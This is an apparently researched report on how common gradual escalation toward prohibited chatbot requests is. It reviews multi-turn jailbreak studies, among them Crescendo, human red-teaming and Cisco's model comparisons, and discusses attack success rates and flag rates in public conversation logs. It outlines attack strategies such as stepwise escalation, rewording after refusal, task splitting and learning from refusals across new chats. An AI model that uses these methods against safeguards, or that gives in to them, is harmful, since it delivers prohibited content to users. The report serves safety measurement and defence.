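# How often users of deployed chatbots escalate gradually toward prohibited requests

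## What counts as gradual escalation?

In gradual escalation, a chatbot conversation opens with requests that the provider accepts and moves in steps to one that the provider prohibits. Security researchers know it mainly as a method of attack, and Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2025) named one version Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. But a conversation can follow the same pattern without an attacker, and the method's success rate in a laboratory doesn't show how often ordinary users escalate this way. Counting the pattern first requires deciding which conversations to include, and that is hard to do.

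### Turns, rules and refusals

Here, a turn is one user message together with the chatbot's reply. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) count turns the same way in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* Their 777,453 English conversations contain 1,498,473 turns, fewer than two per conversation, and come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats from sites where people try out and compare models. Other researchers count each message as a turn. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of eight "turns" for the conversations its team collected, and two for both LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, another large public log. Its totals make sense only if a turn is a single message, so these medians equal four turns and one turn as defined here. A conversation of one turn cannot escalate, and by the paper's figures more than 60% of the conversations in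 each public log are that short.

A prohibited request is a request for something that the provider's usage policy forbids the chatbot to supply. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid using its services for weapons development, malicious hacking, harassment and fraud, as well as academic dishonesty and real-money gambling. OpenAI monitors use and may withdraw access from people who break the rules, though they can appeal. It also grants some partners exceptions case by case, so a request that breaks the rules for one customer may be permitted for another.

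Within the conversation, the main barrier is that developers train their models to refuse prohibited requests. Many also run moderation classifiers, which are models that score a text for categories such as sexual content, violence or harassment. These classifiers detect kinds of content that a policy may allow, so a high score does not necessarily mean that a rule was broken. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to supply what its training or set-up should make it refuse. The glossary of NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, describes it as an attack by the system's own user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Because this definition requires intent, a user who gets past a restriction unknowingly has not jailbroken the model.

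### Four patterns that resemble it

A novelist drafting a romance with a chatbot escalates gradually if they ask for a plot outline, then the lovers' first meeting, then a kiss, then a night together, each scene slightly franker than the last, until they ask for a sexually explicit scene that the provider forbids. Not every provider forbids such scenes. OpenAI's list of prohibited content includes sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content, but not explicit scenes between adults in general.

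If the novelist asks for the forbidden scene in the opening message, that is a direct prohibited request, even if later messages ask for more detail. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) makes the same distinction. In its training data for an attack detector, "gradual escalation" covers conversations that begin on a benign topic and steer towards harm over 6 to 34 turns, while conversations that start harmful and become more specific have their own category. A conversation that starts with a harmful aim and moves on to innocent-looking questions does not count either. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) test models on this pattern separately in *MTMCS-Bench* and call it context-switch risk.

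Now suppose the novelist spends five turns on the plot and a sixth on a tax return, then asks for an explicit scene about two strangers. The prohibited request comes late, but nothing led up to it. Sudden changes of request are common. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that 40.40% of user messages in WildChat are new requests within an ongoing conversation, some of them on an unrelated topic. Jin and colleagues found only 12.5% in their own data, probably in part because the WildChat figure includes new requests on the same theme, such as another sentence to translate. Even the lower figure is large enough that counting late onsets, where the first flagged message comes after the opening turn, is not a reliable way to count gradual escalations, because late onsets include sudden changes too.

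Persistence after refusal is a different pattern, in which the chatbot declines to write the scene and the novelist asks again, perhaps in other words. The first request had already crossed the line, so repeating it isn't escalation. Persistence doesn't imply bad faith either. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) started from 398 queries that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. They simulated 5,970 conversations in which the user follows up an unhelpful answer by explaining the purpose, rewording the question or disputing the refusal, which they describe as the complement of multi-turn jailbreaking. On the first turn, the 14 models they tested supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of the harmless information the simulated user needed, so an honest user would have good reason to try again.

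Task splitting, finally, means dividing a prohibited task into parts that look harmless, often across conversations or accounts. If the novelist gets the scene in fragments from several chats and joins them together, no single conversation escalates and perhaps none contains a prohibited request, so a search for escalating conversations would miss them all. The label needs a restriction because people break large jobs into pieces all the time. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, reserve the label for cases where the division is itself the strategy and tell their raters not to apply it to ordinary step-by-step questioning.

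### Planned escalation and unplanned drift

Escalation is planned if the user had the prohibited goal from the start, and is unplanned drift if nobody intended it when the conversation began. This distinction affects what a provider should do, but it is the hardest one to settle from a log.

The novelist's messages could be word for word the same whether the user invented the novel as a cover for getting explicit text, was writing a novel whose characters went further than expected, or had always planned an explicit chapter and never read the provider's policy. The last case is planned escalation by the definition above, because the writer had the prohibited goal from the outset. But it is not a jailbreak in NIST's sense, because the writer was not trying to get around a restriction.

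The shape of the conversation can't identify the planner by itself, because people normally narrow down a topic when they use chatbots. Jin and colleagues classed 57.0% of user messages as extending, deepening or building on the previous task. *OnePred* (2026), a study of predicting users' next queries, found that over half of the moves from one query to the next go deeper into the same topic. An honest student of chemistry, or of any other subject, asks a long run of increasingly specific questions. The training data for the attack detector described above included harmless conversations of this kind to keep it from flagging them all.

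Liu and colleagues' benchmark contains 12,032 short dialogues about images. In the part that deals with escalation, each unsafe dialogue has a safe twin with the same first two user messages and a different third. One pair concerns a picture of people near a cliff edge, and its safe version ends with a question about protective equipment for hikers. After two turns, neither a person nor a program could tell the twins apart. Software wrote these dialogues to fit the design, so they show that innocent and harmful conversations can share an opening, but not how often real ones do.

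The timing of misuse within a session does not reliably show whether the user planned it. Zeng and colleagues found that attempts to override a model's restrictions were concentrated in the first message, whereas insults and threats built up as a session went on. Their rates describe traffic on a testing site, not chatbot use in general. They interpret the early attempts as premeditated and the later abuse as frustration that arose during the session, which is plausible for those two behaviours. But a user who plans to escalate gradually opens with something harmless, so sorting by timing alone would group that user with people who drifted toward prohibited requests without planning to.

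Asking users about their motives would be better than guessing. Jin and colleagues had 1,058 participants attach private notes to their conversations, giving their reasons for sending messages and their reactions to the replies. The participants wrote 10,174 notes, and leading models had trouble inferring these thoughts from the conversation. The participants came from Prolific, a recruitment platform for research studies, and were doing everyday tasks under observation, so few can have had much to hide. A deliberately concealed motive should be even harder to infer.

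The chatbot, as well as the user, may escalate. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports simulated conversations between chatbots and users with mental-health vulnerabilities, in which concerning behaviour by the chatbot increased over successive turns. In some conversations the risk stayed low. In others it rose gradually, appeared early and persisted, or rose and then subsided. "Escalation" there refers to the chatbot's replies, and the simulated user need not ask for anything that a policy forbids. Figures from such studies therefore cannot simply be added to a count of escalating requests, even where both use the same word.

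### A scale for the steps

The steps in a conversation are easier to grade than the user's motive, which usually can't be determined. Miah and colleagues built a defence that scores the whole conversation from 1 to 5 before each reply. The table applies their levels to the novelist, again assuming the provider forbids explicit scenes.

| Score | Level | Prescribed response | The novelist's latest message |
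|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benign request | Answer | A plot outline for a romance |
| 2 | Sensitive but benign request | Answer | A love scene within the rules |
| 3 | Harmful direction | Help within limits | After a run of ever franker scenes, the dialogue that leads into the next one |
| 4 | Disguised request demanding harm | Decline | An ending for the chapter that only a forbidden scene could supply |
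| 5 | Overtly harmful request | Decline | A plain request for the forbidden scene |

A conversation moves from 2 to 3 when the pattern of turns makes a harmful direction more apparent than any single message would. It moves from 3 to 4 when a natural, helpful answer to the current message would have to contain prohibited material. The line between 3 and 4 is the useful one for counting, because it depends on what an answer would have to say rather than on a judgement about where the user is heading. A gradual escalation begins at 1 or 2 and reaches 4 or 5 by steps. A leap from 1 to 5 is a sudden change, and a conversation that stops at 3 never reaches a prohibited request, whatever the user intended.

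The scale still depends partly on intent. Level 5 is for conversations in which harmful intent is plain, and a novelist who openly asks for a forbidden scene fits there awkwardly, because the request is open but its purpose is harmless. Miah and colleagues also tell raters to treat persistent rewording after refusals as a strong sign of an adversary, although the users Zheng and colleagues imagined do this for good reasons. As a partial safeguard, before choosing a score the rater writes out the best innocent reading of the conversation and the best hostile one, and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. The two ratings are independent, so an ambiguous conversation can score in the middle on both. When a film composer asked for a melody for an erotic film, the defence rated the innocent reading 8 and the hostile one 3, and helped. A rival system refused, apparently because of the topic.

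People can apply the scale consistently, at least to clear material. Two trained graduate students independently rated 200 conversations, each cut off at a user message. Their scores had a weighted kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The students agreed less with the language model that labelled the training data, at 0.86 and 0.84. On the choice between answering, limiting help and declining, their agreement with the model fell to 0.82 and 0.81, because a score of 3 means limited help and a score of 4 means refusal, so a one-point difference there changes the response. Of the 200 conversations, 125 came from attack software pursuing a harmful goal. Raters would presumably disagree more about real users who are unsure what they want.

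### Three quantities that are easily confused

The question of how common gradual escalation is can refer to any of three fractions, which have different denominators.

- The **attempt rate** is the share of all conversations in which a user tries the approach.
- The **share of violations** is the proportion of policy-violating conversations, meaning those with at least one prohibited request, that reached it by gradual escalation.
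- The **attack success rate** is the share of attempts that obtain prohibited output.

Some invented figures show how far apart these can lie. Say that a provider handles 1,000,000 conversations, that 10,000 contain a prohibited request, that 500 of the 10,000 escalated gradually, and that 300 of the 500 got what they asked for. The attempt rate is 0.05%, the share of violations 5% and the success rate 60%. The first two are linked by a simple product:

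attempt rate = (share of conversations with a prohibited request) × (share of those that escalated gradually)

Here that is 1% × 5% = 0.05%. The formula is useful because researchers may be able to estimate its two factors from different sources. The word "attempt" is slightly imprecise, though, because a count from logs includes people who drifted into a prohibited request without intending to and misses planners who gave up before making one.

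The share of violations that involve gradual escalation has to be measured in real traffic. Gradual escalation accounts for 4,986 of the 48,339 attack conversations in the detector's training data, about a tenth, but its builders assembled that mixture to train a model, so the figure doesn't measure how often users escalate.

A high attack success rate is not evidence of a high attempt rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the success rate as the fraction of attacks judged successful, and shows that its value depends on which harmful goals the testers choose, the conditions under which they attack, and who or what does the judging. It does not depend on how often people outside the laboratory attack. In the invented example, reducing the 500 escalations to 5, of which 3 succeed, divides the attempt rate by a hundred and leaves the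 success rate at 60%. In laboratory tests, the testers supply every attack themselves. Miah and colleagues ran each of their attack methods on all 120 harmful goals in their test set, which makes the attempt rate 100% by design. An effective method may become common among users because people repeat what works. But most users may never have heard of it, and those who can get the same thing with a single message have no reason to send ten. Only records of what users do could show how common it becomes.

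## How well does gradual escalation work in laboratory tests?

Concern about gradual escalation grew out of two 2024 studies of models that their developers have since replaced. Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft released Crescendo that year and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They tried it on ChatGPT, Anthropic's chatbot, two versions of Google's Gemini and two of Meta's Llama models, and reported high success rates on all of them. They also automated the method and tested it on part of AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, where it outperformed earlier jailbreaks by 29–61% on GPT-4 and 49–71% on Gemini Pro.

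The other study came from Scale, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had people attack defended models over several turns. Automated single-turn attacks succeeded against these defences less than 10% of the time. The human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time on HarmBench, another list of harmful requests. Scale's published dataset contains 2,912 prompts from 537 jailbreak conversations, an average of about 5.4 per conversation.

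This comparison changed two things at once, replacing programs with people and single messages with multi-turn conversations. A skilled person limited to a single message might also have beaten the programs. Li and colleagues gave the automated side some extra chances by including a baseline that counted as a success if any of six attacks worked, but that doesn't separate the effect of the turns from the effect of the people.

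### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They work for Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems. They sent each model 2,006 single-turn prompts and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all the models, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. The table gives the success rates for seven of the models.

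| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

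The falls for Amazon's Nova models are more informative about the method than the rises for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, which attracted most of the attention. An attacker with several turns can always open with the message that would have worked on its own, so if the two tests had used the same goals and equally good messages, extra turns could not have halved Nova Lite's rate. The two sets of attacks must therefore have differed in more than the number of turns. They can't have matched one to one, because there were 2,006 prompts and roughly 466 multi-turn attacks per model. These differences could also account for part of the rises.

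The multi-turn rates pool five strategies, only one of which is gradual escalation. Two of the others correspond to persistence after refusal and task splitting. Across all 15 models, gradual escalation had the lowest success rate of the five, at 20.04%, and role-play had the highest, at 29.89%. Within every strategy, the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of strategy.

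There are other reasons to doubt the exact percentages. Cisco's team chose its prompts partly for their high success rates, which pushes the results up. The multi-turn attacks came from 1,456 conversations, almost five per conversation, but the published error margins were calculated as if every attack were independent, so they are probably too narrow.

Cisco's commercial interest also deserves some weight. Its summary concludes that protection has to move outside the model, and says that the findings inform its own product, AI Defense. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), an earlier Cisco study, used one of the company's products to test eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. Multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn ones. Cisco's interest doesn't make the figures wrong, and researchers without a product to sell have also found high multi-turn success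 rates. But Cisco selected the attacks and defined success, and it benefits if customers conclude that models can't protect themselves.

### Models released since

Newer models generally resist multi-turn attacks better, but to varying degrees. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) tested two automated multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, with a limit of five turns. The more successful attack worked against GPT-5.6 Luna 13.8% of the time, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 23.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 46.5%. Against Llama-3.3-70B, an older open-weight model, it worked 80.5% of the time. Giving failed attacks five more turns raised the three newer models' rates to 22.0%, 34.0% and 54.7%.

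The developers' reports suggest stability more than dramatic improvement. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5's multi-turn behaviour as in line with that of Opus 4.8. It reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests but gave undesirable answers to harmful single-turn requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Multi-turn and single-turn performance can evidently change independently, as they did in Cisco's data. Anthropic also says that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in the conversation than previous models did, which is desirable when users escalate gradually.

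Other recent tests cover jailbreaks in general. In OpenAI's *path to astra*, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would spend to find a reusable jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. A jailbreak that worked in every field tested cost $58 to find for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. These tests don't isolate the effect of extra turns, but their results vary so much between models that it is hard to give a single current success rate.

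### Extra turns or extra tries?

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), a small study, seems to contradict the idea that the danger comes from long conversations. It used an automated attacker to pursue five harmful goals with each of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, in one conversation of up to ten turns per goal. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three on the first message and one on the second. In the others, the models settled into refusing as the conversation went on.

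Four successes in 15 conversations are too few to establish much. Even if the conversations were independent, a standard 95% interval for the success rate would run from about 11% to 52%. The attacker was also poorly suited to the task, because Owiredu-Ashley had trained it on single messages. In earlier trials with longer conversations, its messages gradually drifted from its goal and began thanking the other model for its insights. More importantly, it pursued the harmful goal from the first message. Under this report's definitions, that is a direct request followed by persistence after refusal, so *ADVERSA* hardly tests gradual escalation. Only one of the 12 conversations that got past the first message without a jailbreak ended in one, which suggests that persisting after a refusal achieves little.

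Studies that do find an advantage for long conversations face a different objection, which is that every extra turn is also another try. If each try had the same chance *p* of success, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success in *N* tries would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

At GPT-5.4's single-turn success rate of 2.74%, at least one of ten independent tries would succeed 24% of the time, which is almost exactly the model's multi-turn rate in Cisco's tests. At Gemini 3 Pro's single-turn rate of 18.10%, at least one of seven tries would succeed 75% of the time, slightly above its multi-turn rate. Increases of this size from single-turn to multi-turn success rates therefore do not by themselves show that the gradual build-up of a conversation weakens a model.

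Real tries are not independent, however, because a model that has refused a request will often refuse it again. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly replayed Scale's human-written conversations against GPT-4.1-mini. According to one automated judge, 40.2% succeeded on the first run. If the tries had been independent, 92% would have succeeded within five runs, but the actual figure was 50.0%, rising to 55.7% after ten. To gain much more from extra tries, an attacker has to change something between them.

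*SEMA-Auto* (2026) argues that if a multi-turn attack counts as successful whenever any of its *N* turns works, a fair comparison gives the single-turn attacker *N* attempts. The alternative is to score only the final turn, so that each attack gets one chance, but many published comparisons use neither method.

Song and colleagues' own comparison has a related problem, because the multi-turn attacks in their benchmark had already worked on a panel of models, whereas the single-turn prompts came from a different generator. The benchmark contains 10,389 multi-turn attacks on 2,665 distinct harmful goals. Its advantage over single-turn prompts grew with the number of turns, and in categories where single-turn prompts did worst, six-turn attacks raised success by up to 44.8 points. The result also depends on the judge. For a small DeepSeek model, one automated judge put the benchmark's success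 rate at 83.3% and another at 26.6%. Human raters agreed with the first judge on 77.2% of a sample and with the second on 13.4%, although the first also marked many harmless answers as harmful.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, come closer to separating the effect of a longer conversation from the effect of repeated attempts. They tested models on jobs such as sorting support tickets, where an attacker tries to make the model break a rule, for instance by revealing a password. The attacker had up to 15 attempts and could learn from each one, but every attempt started a fresh session, so no conversation could gradually escalate. On the first attempt, the success rate was between 0% and 1% for each of three leading models. Within 15 attempts, it reached 7.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Repeated attempts can evidently raise the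 success rate well above that of a single message, even without gradual escalation.

Two smaller experiments in the same study help explain the gains. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests. Without that record, it succeeded in none, despite having just as many attempts. When the target could also remember the earlier attempts, the attacker's success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5%. One would expect a rise if a long shared history made the model more likely to give in. Each experiment covered only three scenarios, and attacks on a model at work may differ from those on a chatbot. Still, these are the most direct tests of the question, and they suggest that learning from replies matters more than the number of tries or the length of the conversation.

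Crescendo seems to depend less on repeated attempts than rival methods do. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, ran five multi-turn methods on 159 HarmBench requests, first with up to 50 messages per request and then with at most ten and fewer retries. On GPT-5, the smaller budget lowered the success rates of three methods by 20 to 35 percentage points, while Crescendo's went from 24.1% to 24.8%. Crescendo also held up better than most when three judges had to agree. That rule lowered its success rate on GPT-5 from 24.1% to 19.0%, while another method built on gradual steps fell from 71.1% to 12.0%. With both restrictions in place, Crescendo succeeded 18.3% of the time on GPT-5 and 67.3% on the older GPT-4o. The experiment shows that Crescendo doesn't need many retries, but because even the smaller budget allowed ten messages, it doesn't show that Crescendo would beat ten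 separate single-turn attempts.

Wei and colleagues took successful multi-turn attacks, removed the earliest messages and ran the rest in a new conversation. For attacks of three to five turns, about half of the messages were enough on average to get the same result. For two-turn attacks, the last message alone was enough more than half the time. Some of these shorter versions may have worked by luck, since each one was a new try. Even so, five-turn attacks needed two or three of their messages on average, which suggests that some of the build-up contributes.

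Tests outside ordinary chat also give mixed results. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), one model attacks another that controls software tools. The attacker's peak success rate in training was 73.1% with a single turn and 77.4% with up to three turns. *APort Vault* (2026) compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks on a model that authorises payments. One family of attacks caused 112 forbidden transfers in 2,183 multi-turn attempts, but only one in 2,184 single-turn attempts. For the other families, the difference was tiny or absent. Most multi-turn studies report averages, which would not show this variation between families.

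Extra turns therefore probably matter in themselves for some attacks on some models, but much of the reported advantage comes from the chance to learn and try again. This affects what to look for in real traffic, because someone who learns from refusals can apply the lesson in a new chat. The logs would then show a series of short conversations instead of one that escalates.

### What the tests assume

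All these designs give the attacker a harmful goal before the first message, so any gradual escalation in them is planned, in the terms used here. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index for current models, describes its tests as simulating "a motivated actor", and the description fits the other studies too. The results provide little evidence about unplanned drift, and it isn't clear whether they would overestimate or underestimate how often it leads to prohibited output. A user who drifts has no strategy and doesn't study each reply for signs of progress, which should make prohibited output less likely. But the innocent part of the conversation is genuine, so the model has fewer signs of harmful intent to detect.

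The attackers can also send many messages without having their accounts closed. Zhang and colleagues' larger budget allows up to 7,950 messages per method for each model, and an attack ends only when it succeeds or runs out of budget. A real user who behaved like this would risk attracting attention. OpenAI says it looks for abuse both during and after conversations, has improved how its safeguards handle context from other conversations, and treats accounts it considers higher-risk differently.

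Some tests also omit protections within the conversation. Conley and Chang measured models without the system prompts (standing instructions from the operator) and content filters that a finished product may have. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through its programming interface without a system prompt, in both single-turn and multi-turn tests.

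In other ways, the tests understate how effective attacks could be. Most of the attackers are programs, and Jain and colleagues point out that an attacking model can refuse to try some strategies that a person would use. FAR.AI found that for some models, expertise in jailbreaking increased the number of reusable jailbreaks tenfold. A laboratory rate can therefore be too high for an ordinary user of a chat product and too low for an expert.

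Conley and Chang write that multi-turn evaluation matters because "it is where attackers operate", and they list gradual escalation among the things real adversaries do. But they also warn against treating their report's findings as an estimate of real-world prevalence.

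## How common are prohibited requests of any kind in public conversation logs?

The share of conversations that contain any prohibited request is an upper limit on the share in which users attempt gradual escalation. AI companies hold most of the records needed to measure this and seldom release them, so outside researchers rely on a few public logs, none of which is a random sample of chatbot use.

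### Whose conversations the logs contain

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a million conversations recorded on their own website between April and August 2023. Visitors could use 25 models for free without registering, and consented by accepting the terms of use. The conversations came from 210,479 IP addresses and averaged 2.02 turns. Almost half were with Vicuna-13B, an early open model without safety training. Some groups of near-identical prompts look automated.

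WildChat's users opted in more explicitly. Ai2, a research institute, gave them free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to record their conversations. The first million conversations date from April 2023 to April 2024 and average 2.54 turns. The service ran on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Ai2 says the users were mainly developers and others connected to IT. The service required no account, and Ai2 suspects that this anonymity encouraged conversations people would avoid on sites that require one.

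An enlarged version, WildChat-4.8M, extends to July 2025. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared it with conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They found that WildChat over-represents heavy, proficient users and does not represent typical use. Much of the traffic in the later months is bulk prompts that apply one template to tasks such as translation, rather than conversation, so they excluded everything from September 2024 onwards from their main analysis. Bulk prompts would lower the flag rate even if users' behavior had not improved.

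Their study measures what kinds of tasks people bring and how well those tasks go, not toxicity, so it doesn't give a flag rate for the enlarged set. Anyone calculating one would first have to check what the publishers had removed. *sharetrawl*, a newer collection, criticizes public datasets for often redacting harmful output and cites a version of WildChat as an example.

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, searched web archives for the public links that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude can create to share conversations. They found 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025. They treat creating a link as consent to public visibility, though someone who made one for a colleague may not have expected researchers to find it. Users chose which conversations to share, which biases the sample, but they did not know while chatting that researchers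 would read them, so that knowledge could not have affected what they wrote.

ShareChat's conversations average 4.62 turns, more than twice the average in LMSYS-Chat-1M, but a few very long ones raise that figure. The median is two turns for ChatGPT and Claude and one for the other three services, so even in ShareChat a large share of conversations are too short for gradual escalation.

*sharetrawl* extends ShareChat to nine services and 244,484 conversations. At least 104,778 of them are from 2026, which makes it the most current of these logs. Its maintainers say that shared conversations don't represent all usage, because people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous".

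### What the classifiers flagged

The table gives the main flag rates. The per-message rates, including those for the two older logs, come from Yan and colleagues. Detoxify is a free classifier that scores text for toxicity.

| Log | What was counted | Classifier | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | User messages | OpenAI Moderation | 3.08% |
| WildChat, first million | User messages | OpenAI Moderation | 6.05% |
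| ShareChat | User messages | OpenAI Moderation | 2.9% |
| ShareChat | User messages | Detoxify, score above 0.1 | 4.1% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Conversations with any flagged message | OpenAI Moderation | 5.4% |
| ShareChat | Conversations with any flagged message | OpenAI Moderation | 9.4% |
| ShareChat | Conversations with any flagged message | Detoxify, score above 0.1 | 10.6% |
| *sharetrawl* | Whole conversations | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | 6.15% |

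Yan and colleagues' conclusion that ShareChat is substantially less toxic than its predecessors holds only per message, and only against WildChat, since the difference from LMSYS-Chat-1M is tiny. Per conversation, the order reverses, and ShareChat has a much higher rate. Longer conversations contain more messages that could be flagged. OpenAI also changed its classifier between the two studies, so part of the gap may reflect that change rather than user behavior.

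Within a single log, the rate varies widely between models. Zheng and colleagues counted conversations with flagged user text for seven of the models on their site. By their figures, the share was 2.3% for GPT-3.5 and 22.8% for Vicuna-33B. Users seem to have chosen certain models for certain purposes. For harassment, Zeng and colleagues found that most of the variation between models was already present in users' opening messages.

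Flag rates vary similarly among the services in *sharetrawl*, where the judge flagged 10.37% of Grok conversations, 4.13% of ChatGPT's and 2.28% of Perplexity's. Grok accounts for a third of the collection and more than half of the flags, and without it the overall rate would fall from 6.15% to about 4.1%. Since the mix of services reflects which links the maintainers could find rather than how many people use each service, the overall rate does not clearly apply outside the collection.

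### Why a flag is not a violation

LMSYS-Chat-1M and *sharetrawl* have similar rates of flagged conversations (5.4% and 6.15%), but the flagged content is very different. Of the 54,427 flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, 62% had a flag for sexual content. In *sharetrawl*, only 13% of flagged conversations have that label, while 84% are labeled "misinformation", which could fit a chatbot's false answer to an innocent question as easily as a request for propaganda. The two rates therefore measure largely different things, and the table does not show that about one conversation in ten or twenty breaks the rules.

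Much flagged text is probably permitted. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) examined more than 500,000 English conversations from the first WildChat release and found that over a third involved fiction, with erotica and fan fiction especially popular. A classifier that looks for sexual or violent text will flag many such stories, whether or not the provider forbids them. On the LMSYS site, OpenAI's classifier flagged requests for erotica even when visitors sent them to Vicuna, which isn't an OpenAI model.

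Flagged messages tend to be requests. Zeng and colleagues checked 223 messages that OpenAI's classifier had flagged for harassment or hate but that contained none of the hostile phrases on their own list. Only 8.1% were hostile toward the chatbot. Most of the others asked it to produce toxic content, such as racist jokes, and some of those requests would break most providers' rules.

The flags can also miss prohibited requests, which is harder to notice. Zheng and colleagues report categories for sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm, but not for fraud, hacking or academic cheating, and a polite request for a phishing email may contain no toxic words. The flagged share is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of conversations with a prohibited request, because it includes permitted erotica and omits polite requests for help with fraud. Nobody has published the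 sizes of these two errors for these logs.

The share of conversations containing prohibited requests is a poor guide to how many people make them, because a few users can account for many conversations. Gupta and colleagues found that heavy users dominate the fiction in WildChat, and one of them submitted versions of the same time-travel romance in more than 30 conversations. That story was harmless, but a user equally persistent about something prohibited would add as many conversations to the prohibited count. Zeng and colleagues report that 37.4% of flagged user messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M exactly repeat an earlier flagged one.

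### Two million conversations and a broad definition of jailbreaking

The largest count comes from Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They pooled 2,224,629 conversations from six public collections, with nine tenths coming from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The rest include conversations posted on a sharing site, dialogues written by volunteers and records from two events at the hacking conference DEF CON.

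Creo and colleagues scored the text for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, using Detoxify for most collections and OpenAI's scores for LMSYS-Chat-1M, and set the threshold at 0.5. User text was toxic in 110,229 conversations, or 4.95%. In 36,288 of those, about a third, the chatbot's text was toxic too. They call the first group jailbreak attempts and the second successful jailbreaks.

Their definition of jailbreaking covers any conversation that results in harmful, toxic or inappropriate content, "regardless of user intent". They chose it because intent is difficult to measure in logs, but it means the count includes users who never tried to get around a restriction. A user who swears at a chatbot and receives a polite answer counts as a failed jailbreaker, and one who openly asks a permissive model for a lurid story and gets it counts as a successful one.

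The method of sorting conversations is a bigger problem for studying escalation. A conversation counts as an attempt only if the user's text is toxic, and everything else counts as normal, even when the chatbot's reply is toxic. This contradicts the definition, which is about outcomes. A user who led a chatbot to a forbidden scene through a series of mildly worded requests would also be in the normal group, as would anyone who used neutral language to obtain instructions for a crime.

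The success rate of one third also doesn't generalize, because it averages over very different models. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues counted 7,083 Vicuna-33B conversations with flagged user text and 6,721 with flagged replies. For Llama-2-13B-chat, which had safety training, they counted 831 and 53.

Creo and colleagues mainly conclude that the three groups differ little in complexity. They drew a sample of 103,981 conversations, balanced across the collections as far as possible, and compared the groups on measures such as message length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how well the text compresses. They measured each difference with Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a random item from one group scores higher than a random item from the other, minus the probability that it scores lower. A delta of 0 means neither group tends to score higher, and 1 or −1 means the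 groups' scores don't overlap. The average over 36 comparisons was 0.016. Only three exceeded 0.15 in size, and the largest, for length, was 0.20, which means a message from one group would be longer than a message from the other about 60% of the time.

They infer that jailbreaks by real users are no more complex than ordinary conversation, that users are "stuck" at a certain level, and that talk of an escalating arms race is misplaced. The measurements support only the narrower claim that conversations containing toxic words resemble those without them. This is unsurprising if many of the conversations with toxic words are direct requests for erotica or insults. More elaborate attempts in clean language would have ended up in the comparison group.

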